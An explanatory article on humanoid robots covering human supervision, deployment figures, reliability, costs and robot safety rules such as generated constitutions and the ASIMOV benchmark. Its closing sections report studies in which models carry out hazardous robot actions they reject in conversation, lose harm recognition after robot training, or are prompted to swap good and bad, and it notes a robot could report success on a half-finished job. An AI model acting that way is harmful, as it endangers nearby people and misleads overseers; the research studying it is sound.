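# Human roles in specifying, testing and overseeing general-purpose humanoid robots

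## What is a general-purpose humanoid robot, and what work do people do for it?

A humanoid robot has arms, a torso and a roughly human shape, and stands on legs or a wheeled base. A general-purpose robot, which researchers also call a "generalist", is one that its makers intend to do many tasks on instruction, whereas an ordinary industrial robot repeats the one task an engineer has programmed into it. Several companies are trying to build general-purpose humanoids for warehouses, factories and homes, including Agility Robotics, Figure, Tesla and 1X in the United States and Unitree, UBTECH and AGIBOT in China. These robots need people to specify their work and to test, improve and supervise them, often out of sight of anyone watching the robot.

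Doors, stairs, shelves and hand tools suit a body of human size, so a robot with a similar reach can use them without much rebuilding of the site. *Humanoid Factors* (Liu, Sadikoglu and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument and adds that recordings of people at work can help to teach a robot whose body resembles theirs. It defines a humanoid as having a torso, a head that carries sensors, two arms that can work together, two legs, and hands that can shift an object within the grip, and it counts a machine on wheels as a partial version. Melonee Wise, chief product officer of Agility, which makes the two-legged robot Digit, calls the word "humanoid" vague in Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* (2025). She prefers "dynamically stable industrial mobile manipulators", where "dynamically stable" means that the robot needs power and control to keep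 its balance.

### The parts of the robot

Digit 5, which Agility plans to offer for early access in the first half of 2027, is 1.81 metres tall and weighs 129 kilograms, according to techAU's *Agility Robotics lifts the cage*. Its arms end in grippers that a technician can swap to suit the job. Figure's robot has five-fingered hands.

The robot's sensors measure its surroundings and its own body. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* lists cameras in the head and palms, fingertip sensors that respond to forces as small as three grams, and joint position sensors. Gao, Gautam and colleagues point out in *Physical AI* (2026) that a camera image shows the shape of a container but may not show how heavy or slippery it is, or whether the hand is already touching it. Liu and colleagues note that many current programs for handling objects fail when the camera's view differs from the one in training.

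A balance controller keeps the robot upright. Lifting a container shifts the robot's weight, and taking a step changes what its arms can reach, so the controller has to coordinate the whole body at once. Figure's version sends commands to the joints a thousand times a second. Figure says it replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code with a small neural network that learned in simulation to copy more than 1,000 hours of human movement. The network takes in the state of the joints and the motion of the body but no camera images, so its input doesn't identify the object in the robot's hands or a person in its way.

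A humanoid robot's policy is the learned program that turns camera images, other sensor readings and an instruction into movements. Many newer policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs). Developers build a VLA on a model trained on images and text, so it takes instructions in ordinary language, such as Figure's example "Carry the bowls to the counter".

In *CLIFT* (2026), a study that adapts the Gemini Robotics On-Device model to humanoid work, the VLA sends target angles for the arms and hands, a walking speed and a direction to face. The balance controller converts these into commands for all the joints. Each batch of targets covers 1.6 seconds, and the VLA plans the next batch only after the robot has carried out the last, so the arms may be acting on a camera image that is more than a second old. The VLA can also run off the robot. In *TANGO* (2026), where a Unitree G1 robot finds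 its way through cluttered surroundings, the VLA runs on a server and streams its movements to a small on-board computer, which corrects the joints about 200 times a second. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports a criticism from the LeVERB project that a fixed set of commands between the VLA and the controller confines humanoids to slow, almost static tasks.

The remaining part is the safety controller, a separate and simpler computer that can stop or limit the robot whatever its policy does. *Built for the Real World* reports that Agility Robotics' third-generation Digit relied on a remote emergency stop alone. An external safety controller came next, but communication problems between it and the robot could make the robot fall, which is not a risk for a machine bolted to the floor. *Agility Unveils Digit 5 Humanoid Robot Built for Cooperatively Safe Work* describes an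 independent controller that makes the robot move around a person who comes too close, stop or sit down. The safety system still uses some learned software, since it relies partly on what Agility calls proprietary AI algorithms to detect people.

### How it differs from a factory arm

An engineer programs a conventional factory arm's movements in advance, and the arm repeats them. Because the path does not vary, the installer knows what space the arm can sweep through and fences it off. OPB's *ChatGPT can help write an essay* (2025) describes a robot that instead learns tasks from demonstrations, using a vision-language-action (VLA) model called OpenVLA. A person steers the robot's arms through a task with joysticks dozens of times, and training on these demonstrations strengthens or weakens connections in the model's neural network. The trained network contains no list of movements for an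 inspector to read. It generates each movement from the camera images, so the robot moves differently if a box is in a different place.

A fence doesn't reliably distinguish humanoids from other industrial robots, because some humanoids also work behind barriers. At a Schaeffler plant in South Carolina, Digit works inside a plexiglass enclosure because it cannot yet detect people, according to Futurism's *Call The Sitter*, which cites reporting by the Wall Street Journal. Agility designed Digit 5 to work without such barriers. "General-purpose" describes the aim of the design better than the robot's current work. Wise said in 2025 that good tasks for Digit were those within a marked work zone, where things come down a line and somebody has to move them elsewhere.

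### Four human tasks in one job

In a warehouse, the humanoid robot Digit lifts plastic containers called totes from a shelf or a wheeled mobile robot and sets them on a conveyor. This job is a simple example of who does what.

People first specify the job. Operators map the work cell in detail in Agility Arc, Agility Robotics' cloud software, and set out the workflow there. QR codes help the robot fix its position relative to the racks. At a site of the logistics company GXO, the workflow also covers a stopped conveyor. Digit stacks the containers to one side and loads them once the belt moves again, according to Agility Robotics' *Tote Load & Unload*. People have to foresee such events and define when the job is done. Gao and colleagues observe that a closed gripper does not prove a secure grasp, and that going through the motions of washing a cup does not show that the cup is clean. The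 container job needs its own observable criterion, such as the container sitting flat on the belt.

The maker tests the robot first, and then outsiders do. techAU reports that Agility's Pittsburgh office leads its engineering tests and validation. Agility Robotics says in *While others build prototypes, Digit is safely at work* that a laboratory recognized by OSHA, the US workplace-safety agency, approved Digit on a customer's production line. It also says that Digit complies with a list of standards, including ISO 12100, under which assessors identify each of a machine's hazards, estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be, and reduce the risk. Such an assessment holds for the operating conditions the assessors considered, meaning the places, objects, people and tasks, and does not hold for every later version of the policy. Gao and colleagues state that newly trained weights, the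 numbers that training adjusts inside a network, require validation before release.

When the robot fails at a task, or a customer wants one it has never done, people improve it by supplying examples. The Miami Herald's *Silicon Valley's humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* describes Fernando Flores, who can spend eight hours a day guiding robot arms as they pour the same cup of coffee. He works for Encord, a San Francisco company that sells recordings of this work to robot makers for up to $1,000 an hour. He moves the mug, changes what stands around the coffee maker, and deletes the attempts that spill. To teach the container job the same way, he would have the arms lift full and empty containers from high and low shelves hundreds of times. Recordings from humanoids are scarce, so developers also use motion capture of people, first-person video and simulation, according to *Vision-Language-Action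 Models*.

When Digit gets stuck, the Arc software shows alerts to the customer's staff, who can troubleshoot and then contact the maker's support, as Agility Robotics explained when it launched Arc. Robotics & Automation News (2025) lists remote monitoring and support of Digit among later additions. Agility's chief executive, Peggy Johnson, told Fortune (2024) that warehouse employees who used to do the physical work were becoming managers of the robots. Johnson has a commercial interest in this account, and the Schaeffler case doesn't fit it well, because the person watching Digit there was an Agility contractor.

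A travelling technician repairs the robots. Agility's advertisement for one, listed on aijobs.app as *Senior Deployment Specialist*, requires skill in troubleshooting, root-cause analysis and repair, and a willingness to travel 75 to 100 per cent of the time. The technician also supports engineering tests. Testers need to know about faults found during repairs, such as a worn joint that made the robot drop a container.

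### Degrees of human control

Supervising a robot can mean anything from steering its every movement to reading a report the next morning. The table lists kinds of supervision from the most human control to the least, using a container jammed on its shelf as the example.

| Degree of control | What the person does | The jammed container |
|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | Controls the robot's movements directly from a distance | The operator works the container loose with the robot's arms |
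| Remote assistance | Answers a question or picks an option; the robot makes the movements itself | The operator indicates which edge to grip |
| Monitoring with the power to stop | Watches, and halts the robot if necessary | The watcher stops the robot before the shelf tips |
| Review afterwards | Studies the records and changes the task, the policy or the equipment | An engineer finds the jam in the log and alters the workflow |

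Teleoperators can work from another country. In 2026 Gatsby, a San Francisco cleaning service, used a humanoid to clean a US home while the robot's operator was in Mexico, the Miami Herald reports. People monitoring a robot need a working way to stop it. Digit has an emergency-stop button and a gentler "Category 1" stop, which keeps the motors powered while the robot slows down and then cuts the power. Review happens afterwards and relies on records, such as Arc's figures for throughput and mean time between incidents.

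One robot may operate at several of these degrees in a day. A worker can steer Digit between work cells with a hand-held pendant, according to Agility Robotics, and then leave it to run its workflow under supervision. 1X describes its home robot NEO as autonomous by default, but a customer can schedule a company "Expert" to guide it through a chore it cannot do on its own.

### What a video leaves open

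It is hard to tell by watching a robot whether a person is controlling it, because the operator is out of view and the same motors turn whether the commands come from a headset or from a policy. When the Wall Street Journal tested NEO in October 2025, a remote operator explained by voice that they were in another room of the building, according to Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026). Mobile ALOHA, a research robot, had earlier drawn wide attention for sautéing shrimp on film. Stanford Engineering acknowledges in *Meet the robot that learned to sauté shrimp* that some of the tasks in the robot's videos were not autonomous.

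Token Runner, a small explainer site, checked the labels on ten videos from robot makers on 28 October 2026. Three, all from Figure, were labelled as showing a robot acting autonomously. One from AGIBOT had a partial label, five had none, and the site could not check the tenth. A missing label doesn't show whether a robot was autonomous, since Unitree marks some of its posts "Fully Autonomous" and leaves others unmarked. The labels are also the makers' own claims. Figure makes an unusually explicit one about a four-minute film in which its robot empties and reloads a dishwasher, saying that there were no resets and no human intervention. If true, that rules out teleoperation and remote assistance, but someone could still have stood beside the camera with a stop button, and the robot could have failed any number of times before the filmed attempt.

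### Why generality makes the human work harder

For the container job, people can still list the hazards, such as the belt stopping, a container falling, or someone walking into the cell. Engineers have a precise method for these hazards. They define the physical states to avoid, such as a collision or an excessive force, and design the robot to stay out of them.

Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* that this method often falls short for a robot that accepts open-ended instructions. A person who says "clean the kitchen" expects, without saying so, that the robot will not mix bleach with ammonia. Recognizing that danger requires knowing what is in the two bottles, not just their positions and speeds. The paper's term for avoiding such harm is semantic safety, and Sinha and colleagues hold that nobody can list all the rules it would require.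 An employer could avoid the problem by approving only a short list of tasks. That is sensible in a warehouse, but it gives up most of what distinguishes the robot from the arm behind the fence.

Suppose the employer instead tells the container robot to tidy the storeroom. This instruction is shorter than the old workflow and leaves far more unsaid. The robot's human shape may encourage people to give such brief instructions, because they readily attribute understanding to a machine that looks like them, as Liu and colleagues warn. Testers can try only a sample of what the robot might find on the shelves, and trainers can demonstrate only a sample of what it should do there. The person at the monitor has to recognise a danger that nobody listed, and do so before the robot finishes the movement.

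## What can humanoid robots do reliably, and what must improve before they spread?

The humanoid robots with the best working records lift containers onto conveyors in warehouses and load parts on factory production lines. None of these records covers open-ended work such as tidying a storeroom. Most of the figures in them come from the robots' makers or their customers, and they seldom include how often a person had to help.

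Working robots are also much scarcer than installed ones. *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026), an investor newsletter from Nexithon Technologies, cites an estimate by LinkerBot founder Alex Zhou that customers installed about 20,000 humanoids worldwide in 2025, but that the number working was in the low thousands. Most of the others were for entertainment.

### The deployment records

*Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC* (Crowe, 2026) gives Digit's operating hours from the filing that Agility made with the US financial regulator before its stock-market listing. City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* describes the Chinese company Leju's Kuavo robot at ZhaoFeng, which makes wheel-hub bearings for cars. The Bulgarian site Banker.bg describes a test by the British company Humanoid at a Siemens factory in Germany. The success rate in the table is the share of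 attempts that met whatever criterion the company used.

| Robot and site | Task | Hours | Success rate | Speed | Human help | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit, nine customer sites including GXO in Georgia | At GXO, moving containers from mobile robots to conveyors | Over 65,000 at all sites together | About 98% "while on-task" at GXO | Not published | Not published | Crowe; Nexithon Technologies |
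| Kuavo, ZhaoFeng | Loading parts | About 1,000 in a year | Over 98% | 35 to 40 seconds a part | Not stated | City News Service |
| Humanoid's robot, Siemens | Moving and stacking containers | Over 8 | Over 90% of tasks | About 60 containers an hour | Worked "on its own"; no count of interventions | Banker.bg |

The count of containers at GXO has the best support, because it comes from the customer. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026) cites GXO as saying that Digit has moved more than 100,000 there. Neither company says how many robots did this or how long they took, though Agility's investor slides list three robots at GXO. New Market Pitch's *Agility Digit Deployment Tracker (2026)* (2026) suggests that the total passed 100,000 in November 2025. If so, the whole site averaged roughly 190 containers a day over the 17 months or so after the contract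 began. A single robot working at the pace of the Siemens test would move that many in a little over three hours. GXO may have had few containers for Digit to move, so the low average doesn't prove that the robot is slow, but it does mean that the count can't show how Digit copes with a full day's work.

The 98% is harder to interpret because "while on-task" probably leaves out the time when Digit was stopped, charging or waiting for someone to free it. A robot that jammed every hour could still place 98% of its containers correctly between jams. Nexithon Technologies notes that nobody publishes Digit's containers per hour, its uptime (the share of time when it is available to work) or the share of tasks that need a person. The number of robots at some sites is also uncertain. Schaeffler says three Digits work in its US plants, while Agility's slides list eight.

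The figures for Kuavo are hard to reconcile. At 35 to 40 seconds a part, a robot working nonstop would load at least 90 parts an hour, or 90,000 in 1,000 hours. City News Service reports just over 60,000. That is plausible if the 1,000 hours are the combined total for the dozen or so robots and include some waiting, but then each robot worked only about 80 hours in the year. If each robot worked 1,000 hours, it loaded about five parts an hour, so under either reading the robots were not doing a worker's shift.

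The Siemens test lasted only eight hours. At 60 containers an hour, that comes to about 480 containers, and with a success rate just over 90%, nearly 50 of them could have failed. Banker.bg calls the trial only a test and doesn't explain who dealt with the failures. According to Nexithon Technologies' ledger, a robot called PIABOT G2 did much better, completing 2,283 tasks without an error in an eight-hour trial, but the ledger doesn't describe the trials before that one.

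TechTarget's *Humanoid robots not quite ready for primetime* reports that Figure's robots have operated inside a BMW plant for more than two years, but describes this and similar deployments as closer to targeted pilots than to broad rollouts. Two years on site is weak evidence of reliability unless we also know how many hours the robots worked and how often a person had to intervene by helping, correcting, restarting or taking over from them.

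None of the accounts of Digit, Kuavo or the Siemens test mentions an independent check of the success rate. The laboratory that approved Digit on a customer's production line assessed only its safety, and a robot can pass that kind of assessment even if it often drops containers, as long as the drops are harmless. A customer's decision to order more robots is the closest thing to an outside judgement of performance. Agility Robotics (2026) announced in October that GXO would use Digit at two further sites from early 2027. However, according to Nexithon Technologies, GXO's chief executive, Patrick Kelleher, has said that the company has not yet earned a return on its humanoids and expects one in a couple of years.

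### Where Optimus and NEO stand

Tesla announced in October 2026 that it had started producing its humanoid, Optimus, on high-volume lines in Fremont, California. It called the robots "the first production-quality bots we've built" in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production, Musk Eyes 20,000 Units A Week* (2026). Tesla designed the Fremont line to produce a million robots a year. *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) reports that chief executive Elon Musk expects to need at least a year to reach that rate, and expects deliveries to outside companies to begin around the end of 2027. He said the robot's hands, durability and AI all needed more work first.

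This timetable changed little at the shareholders' meeting on 3 December 2026. Musk predicted that the robot would probably reach customers roughly a year later, according to Fakti.bg's *Musk announces new timelines for robotaxis, Optimus humanoid and Tesla chips*, but Tesla gave no price or first delivery date. Infobae's *Elon Musk quiere que Tesla fabrique un Cybercab cada 10 segundos* (2026) interprets this as use in private homes. Home use is more ambitious than the October plan, which began with dangerous or repetitive industrial jobs. MarketBeat's *Tesla Explores Possible SpaceX Combination as Cybercab Takes Center Stage* reports that Musk expected a useful robot, made at scale, around the fourth quarter of 2027.

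Tesla has not said how many robots it has built, as both Tesla Mag and the German article *Tesla Aktie* point out. There is also no public record of Optimus's hours or success rate at any task to compare with Digit's. In October Musk promised a video, within a month or two, of Optimus doing tasks nobody had programmed in advance. Such a video could show that the robot can do a wider range of tasks, but a buyer would still need to know how often it fails.

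1X's home robot NEO is further along in production, but there is hardly any public evidence of it working unaided. The first owners will receive a robot that can do only basic chores by itself, according to SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, and 1X has disabled cooking entirely at first. 1X's own videos show NEO carrying a cup to the kitchen, watering a plant and putting dishes away by itself. In an early press trial, where a person controlled all its movements, NEO took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge and two minutes to fold one garment, and it nearly fell while closing a dishwasher. These times measure the robot's hardware and remote controls, not its ability to work by itself.

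In April, 1X (2026) announced full-scale production at its factory in Hayward, California, and planned to ship the first robots to customers in 2026. At the time, it was sending finished robots to its research laboratory and its own home tests. It had taken more than 10,000 orders in the first five days of sales. By early December, there was no clear public confirmation that a customer had received a robot, and SMARTmania still writes of the first owners in the future tense. Customers outside the United States will have to wait until at least 2027.

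### Hands and touch

A simple gripper is enough to hold a container, but a robot using a screwdriver has to turn it in its hand. Abuelsamen (2026), in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, calls a hand dexterous if it can change an object's position or orientation without putting the object down, and surveys 113 papers on teaching robots to do so. This is difficult because a finger can push on an object but cannot pull it, and the equations that govern the object's motion change every time a finger makes or breaks contact. The hand also hides the object from the camera, so touch sensors help. The grip must also suit the task, because a robot cannot use a hammer that it holds by the head, however securely.

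It is hard to predict a product's performance from research results on such hands. Of the 113 papers, 98 define success, each in a different way. One requires the robot to hold an object 10 centimetres above a table for 20 seconds, while another requires only half a second in simulation. Abuelsamen found the number of trials in only 70 papers, though the survey may have missed it in others. Four models of hand account for almost all the experiments.

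Kuavo needed about 15,000 training grasps before it could hold ZhaoFeng's parts steadily, and it handles parts with an inner diameter of 80 to 120 millimetres. In a home, a robot would have to handle wine glasses, wet cloth and heavy pans with the same hands within a few minutes. NEO's hands can sense touch and control force, but Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, judges that NEO still needs reliable autonomy to manage everyday chores. Wear is also a problem. Musk told investors that robot fingers must be soft enough for delicate objects but survive constant use, and that they cannot heal as skin does.

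### New objects and places

The success rate at ZhaoFeng depended on training in that workshop. City News Service says that a rate above 95% is feasible in a laboratory, but that Leju had to keep refining the training data to hold the rate above 98% on the line, because of oil stains, changing light and people walking about. By the end of this work, the robots could handle more than ten types of part. A customer with different parts and lighting can't assume the same result on the first day.

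Lian Jye Su, chief analyst at the research firm Omdia, told TechTarget that humanoids' performance deteriorates rapidly on tasks their makers have not trained them well for. Makers are trying to widen the range of tasks the robots can do. GXO and the robot maker Apptronik have evaluated Apptronik's Apollo on more than 50 logistics tasks, according to Nexithon Technologies, which gives no success rates. The evaluations took place at Apptronik's own site. Judging whether a robot is ready for wider use would require its success rate in a building new to it, before anyone there has collected data to retrain it.

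### Long tasks and recovery from mistakes

Loading a part is one short action, while clearing a table takes dozens. If each step succeeds with probability *p* and the steps are independent, a task of *n* steps succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. A robot that gets 98% of its steps right completes a 20-step task only about 67% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds about 82% of the time, and at 99.9%, about 98%. To complete 99 in 100 of these tasks without correcting any mistakes, it would have to get about 99.95% of its steps right.

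People also fumble, but they notice and try again. Suppose the robot notices a share *d* of its failed steps and retries each of those once, with the same chance of success. The probability that a step eventually succeeds rises from *p* to *p* + (1 − *p*) × *d* × *p*. If *p* is 98% and *d* is 90%, it rises to about 99.8%. The table shows how often the robot would complete all 20 steps.

| Success per step | No repeats | Notices half its failures | Notices 90% | Notices all |
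|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 32% | 68% | 82% |
| 98% | 67% | 81% | 95% | 99% |
| 99% | 82% | 90% | 98% | 99.8% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 99% | 99.8% | Over 99.9% |

On a long task, a robot that gets 98% of steps right and detects nine in ten of its failures does far better than one that gets 99% right and detects none. Checking each step may therefore be an easier way to complete long tasks than perfecting each movement. A camera may be enough to check that a container is on a belt, but checking whether a screw is tight is harder.

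These numbers are optimistic because some steps can't be retried, such as when the robot has broken a glass, and because failures often share a cause that makes the second attempt fail too. For example, a robot might work perfectly in 49 out of 50 kitchens but fail at every step in the fiftieth, where the lighting is unusual. It would succeed at 98% of steps and complete 98% of its 20-step tasks, compared with 67% if failures were independent, but retrying wouldn't help in the fiftieth kitchen. A buyer therefore can't tell from a single average whether to expect occasional failures everywhere or constant failure in a few places.

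Digit has a workaround for a stopped conveyor because people foresaw that a conveyor might stop. A robot that does many kinds of work would also have to recover from unexpected problems. If it dropped a fork behind the dishwasher, for example, it would have to decide whether to reach for it, leave it or tell someone.

### Speed and cost

Kuavo takes more than twice as long to load a part as a skilled worker at ZhaoFeng, who needs about 15 seconds. A fixed robot arm can do it in as little as 10. Working longer hours can make up for some of the difference. At 37.5 seconds a part, a robot would need 20 hours to match what a worker does in eight. ZhaoFeng wants to bring Kuavo down to 15 seconds.

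City News Service gives two reasons to accept a slower machine. Small factories often switch products, and an engineer can't adapt a conventional arm directly after each change of tools. Conventional arms also struggle with soft packages. Bill Ray, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, says in TechTarget that a company can justify the extra cost only by using a robot for several tasks. Kuavo handles about ten types of part, which is a modest start, but they all belong to one kind of work.

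Agility expects to charge about $8,500 a month to rent a Digit 5, plus a $25,000 deployment fee, according to Crowe. A buyer would pay about $200,000, plus $20,000 for deployment and $36,000 a year for software and maintenance. The investor Dynamo calculates that the rental costs the same as warehouse labour if the robot works about 330 hours a month, roughly two shifts. This calculation implies a labour cost of about $26 an hour and holds only if the robot does as much in an hour as a person does.

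At half a person's pace, Digit 5 would have to work 660 of the roughly 730 hours in a month to break even. Agility claims that it can do more than 20 hours of productive work a day, or about 600 a month. At 600 hours, it would need to reach at least 55% of a person's pace to break even, not counting the cost of supervision. At Kuavo's pace at ZhaoFeng, about 40% of a skilled worker's, it could not break even at this rental price even if it worked every hour of the month. Agility has not published Digit's pace, so we don't know whether it would break even.

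The buyer of the first large batch of Digit 5 robots has protected itself against poor performance. Agility's orders for the robot, worth more than $300 million, come from a single three-year contract for 1,000 units. DonanımHaber's *İlk kez bir insansı robot şirketi halka arz oldu* reports that these orders depend on the robot's speed, uptime and accuracy in placing objects. The buyer is a related party, meaning it has other ties to Agility, according to Nexithon Technologies. Agility's sales were small in 2025, at $1.8 million. Da Costa's *A Humanoid Robot Company Just Hit Wall Street* notes that more than half of that reportedly came from five robots bought by one of Agility's investors.

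### Durability and battery life

Agility bases its prices on a Digit 5 lasting five years. At 330 hours a month, each robot would work nearly 20,000 hours in that time. Agility reports 65,000 hours for all its customers' robots together, little more than three times as many. Those hours can reveal early faults, but they are weak evidence of how a robot will hold up in its fifth year, especially without a count of repairs. Musk has said he wants to be sure that Optimus doesn't wear out after a month. City News Service says that Kuavo meets the required standard for time between failures, but gives no number.

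Batteries are the closer of the two problems to being solved, if the makers' figures hold up. Digit 4 works for two hours for every hour of charging, which allows 16 hours of work a day. Digit 5 is supposed to run for 90 minutes on a nine-minute charge, according to techAU, but Agility had built only about ten of them by November 2026, so there is little experience of that battery in daily use. NEO runs for about four hours, according to the maker's figures cited in *1X NEO Review (2026)* (Mchunu, 2026). That is probably enough for a day's chores in a home, where the robot can charge between them, but a warehouse running through the night would lose hours of work unless charging is quick.

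### Awareness of people and of its own limits

Digit works behind plexiglass at Schaeffler, so it doesn't need to detect people. A robot outside a fenced area has to notice someone crouching behind a shelf as well as someone walking towards it, and allow for what that person will do next. The records from GXO, ZhaoFeng and Siemens include no figure for how often a robot failed to notice somebody.

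Robots' ability to tell when to stop may be measured less than any other. With NEO, the customer decides in advance that a chore is too hard and books a remote session. To make that judgement itself, a robot would have to detect, before or during the task, that the object or situation is beyond what it can handle. In Visual Dexterity, a research system Abuelsamen describes, the controller stops the robot when it predicts that the goal has been reached, and the experimenters measured the error at that moment. A kitchen robot that stopped this way on a wrong prediction would leave the job half done and report success.

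A buyer needs to know both how often the robot carries on when it should have stopped and how often it stops for no good reason. A maker can improve either rate by making the other worse. For example, a robot that asks for help at every step would never make an unnoticed mistake, but it would often stop needlessly. There are no public figures for either rate from the deployments of Digit or Kuavo.

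### Factories, public spaces and homes

Humanoid robots came to factories and warehouses first because employers there can adapt the workplace to the robot. They choose the parts and lighting, mark off the floor and train the staff. They also need the robot to work quickly and rarely stop, because a stopped robot can hold up everything behind it. Samuel Pasquier of Cisco, which sells networking equipment, points out in TechTarget that even a short network interruption can halt operations.

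Operators can't train the people who walk past a robot in a public space. In a shopping centre, children run up to it and people push it to see what happens. A robot there may need very good balance and awareness even for an easy task, such as greeting visitors. Much of the evidence so far comes from public demonstrations. At one in Miami in December 2025, an Optimus fell over backwards, and its hand movements as it fell led people to argue about whether someone had been controlling it remotely, according to *Tesla Aktie*. Ray expects earlier use in healthcare and in "places with space and automated doors", which are easier for a robot to move through.

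Speed matters less in a home, since few owners mind if the robot takes two minutes over a shirt while they are out. Homes are difficult because each contains different things in different places, and the occupants keep moving them. There is also no technician in the next room. A household robot that carries out 50 steps a day and gets 99.9% of them right, a better rate than any in the deployment table, would fail about once every 20 days. A single owner might put up with that, but 10,000 such robots, about the number 1X sold in its first five days, would produce 500 failures a day. Most of these might be as minor as a dropped sock, and none should involve the stove, because 1X has locked cooking.

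## How do people tell the robot what to do and what to avoid?

A request such as "clean the kitchen" is the last and shortest part of a humanoid robot's instructions. The maker has already chosen the recordings and rewards used to train the robot's policy, and has written standing rules about harm. Somebody has also decided where the robot may work and what counts as a finished job. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) places many of these decisions at the research and design stage, when developers set a system's objectives, operating limits and safety constraints.

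| Layer | Who usually writes it | "Clean the kitchen" |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The person using the robot | The three words themselves |
| Success criterion | The maker or the customer | Clear worktops, dishes in the dishwasher, a dry floor |
| Operating conditions | The maker sets the outer limits, and the owner or employer narrows them | This kitchen only, stove off, no small child in the room |
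| Reward or examples | The maker's engineers and the people who record demonstrations | Recordings of people wiping worktops and loading dishwashers |
| Standing rules on harm | The maker, with additions for the site | Never mix cleaning products; never leave plastic on a hot stove |

The resident doesn't mention bleach. A robot could mix it with ammonia, producing a toxic gas, and still meet a criterion about clean worktops. The recordings probably don't help either. Sinha and colleagues note that developers mostly collect examples of experts succeeding, and that teaching a robot about dangerous situations may mean putting people in them. Unless the owner keeps one of the bottles out of the kitchen, the robot has to rely on a standing rule or on what its model has already learned about chemicals.

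A model may lose that knowledge when it is trained to control a robot. *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (2026) used a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal activity, to separate harmful instructions from harmless ones. The probe worked almost perfectly on language and vision-language models before robot training but did much worse afterwards, especially when the harm was only implied.

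Makers are also letting the model partly determine whether a task has succeeded. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* advertises a model that tracks its own progress on video and detects when to move to the next step. A person still has to check that the model's standard for a clean pan, for example, matches the household's.

### Which limits fit in a line of code

An engineer can limit the speed of a robot's arm when a person is within a metre, or the force of its grip on a glass. In *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?*, Bajrami, Elshamouty and Kraus (2026) call a rule a hard constraint if a computer can check both its trigger and the required response from measured values. The rule "Do not hand the tool blade-first" is context-dependent because no single measurement captures it.

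Sinha and colleagues place limits on a spectrum according to how much they depend on context and how long the harm takes to appear. A collision does damage at once, and the robot can predict it mostly from positions and speeds. Bleach in a mop bucket may do no harm until somebody adds ammonia the next day. To prevent that harm, the robot has to recognise the bleach and anticipate what people will do with the bucket.

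Owners can sometimes remove the need for this kind of understanding by changing the kitchen. If the only bottle within reach holds washing-up liquid, the robot doesn't have to recognise ammonia. This is easy for one known hazard but doesn't protect against hazards nobody has thought of, which is why researchers have tried to generate safety rules in bulk.

### Robot constitutions and the ASIMOV benchmark

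A robot constitution is a list of rules in ordinary language that developers put before each request to the model. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind generated such lists automatically and built the ASIMOV benchmark to test them.

The researchers started with harmless video frames from robots and people wearing head cameras. A vision-language model proposed an edit that would make the scene dangerous, such as adding a small child, and an image generator made the edit. The vision-language model then generated several contexts for the image, with good, bad and neutral instructions for each, and wrote rules against the bad ones. An image with a chainsaw added to a table led to a rule against pointing a running chainsaw at any living being.

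The team combined these rules into constitutions, leaving out rules that repeated or conflicted with earlier ones. They also had a model invent a situation in which a rule would give a bad result, then rewrite the rule to cover it. For example, Isaac Asimov's First Law forbids a robot to injure a human, so a robot surgeon that followed it strictly might refuse to perform a life-saving operation. Under the amended law, the robot should minimise harm.

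Injury reports from about 100 US hospitals supplied test questions, while the rules in the generated constitutions came entirely from the images. People judged whether instructions were undesirable, producing 1,140 labels across the benchmark. A model's score is the share of its answers that match these labels. The table shows scores for Gemini 1.5 Pro, including when the prompt told it to swap good and bad but still obey any constitution.

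| Rules given to the model | Normal | Good and bad swapped | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

In normal use, the best list of rules, or constitution, adds only about four percentage points, and the three words "Do no harm" score 86.3%. The long list matters more when someone has tampered with the model's values. Sermanet and colleagues acknowledge that even this comparison favours the rules, because a model without a constitution is asked whether an instruction is undesirable, while a model with one is asked only whether the instruction breaks a rule.

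More amendments don't always improve a constitution. Ten rounds of amendment lowered the Three Laws' average score to 67.7%. Sermanet and colleagues want people to review every constitution carefully before using it, but the winning list runs to about 298,000 characters, roughly the length of a short novel. A list of 32 rules scored 82.3% with about 12,500 characters, which an owner could read in about ten minutes.

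A successor, ASIMOV-2.0, adds video and the physical limits of a particular robot. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) had five people rate each written scenario and video, and dropped items the raters disagreed on. This makes the answer key more reliable but removes the ambiguous situations that a household robot will also meet.

Three leading models of September 2025 identified the most likely injury in a written scenario 92.3% of the time on average. The best model correctly judged how an action would affect the danger only 74% of the time. Accuracy at recognising risks was also lower on video, by 27% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40% for GPT-5.

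The models did worst at applying limits to what they saw. In one prompt, the robot could lift at most 10 kilograms with one arm and 20 with both, and the model had to point to objects the robot could handle. Across prompts of this type, models pointed to a forbidden object in 38.6% to 75% of cases. Even a numerical limit can require understanding, because the model has to estimate from a picture how much a full pan weighs. A force sensor could measure the weight, but only after the robot had started to lift the pan.

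### From right answers to safe behaviour

*Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting* (2026) reports that a leading model rejects the idea of leaving a knife among children's toys when asked in conversation, but starts the task and reaches for the knife when given the same instruction while controlling a robot arm. The paper attributes this to the control software it studied, which requires every call to the model to return a movement towards the user's goal. The model can give up on a goal it can't achieve, but has no equivalent option for one it shouldn't pursue. In this set-up, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra refused none of 15 hazardous trials and completed the harmful task in four. A separate check on whether to act at all would have stopped all 15 without flagging any of the harmless comparison tasks.

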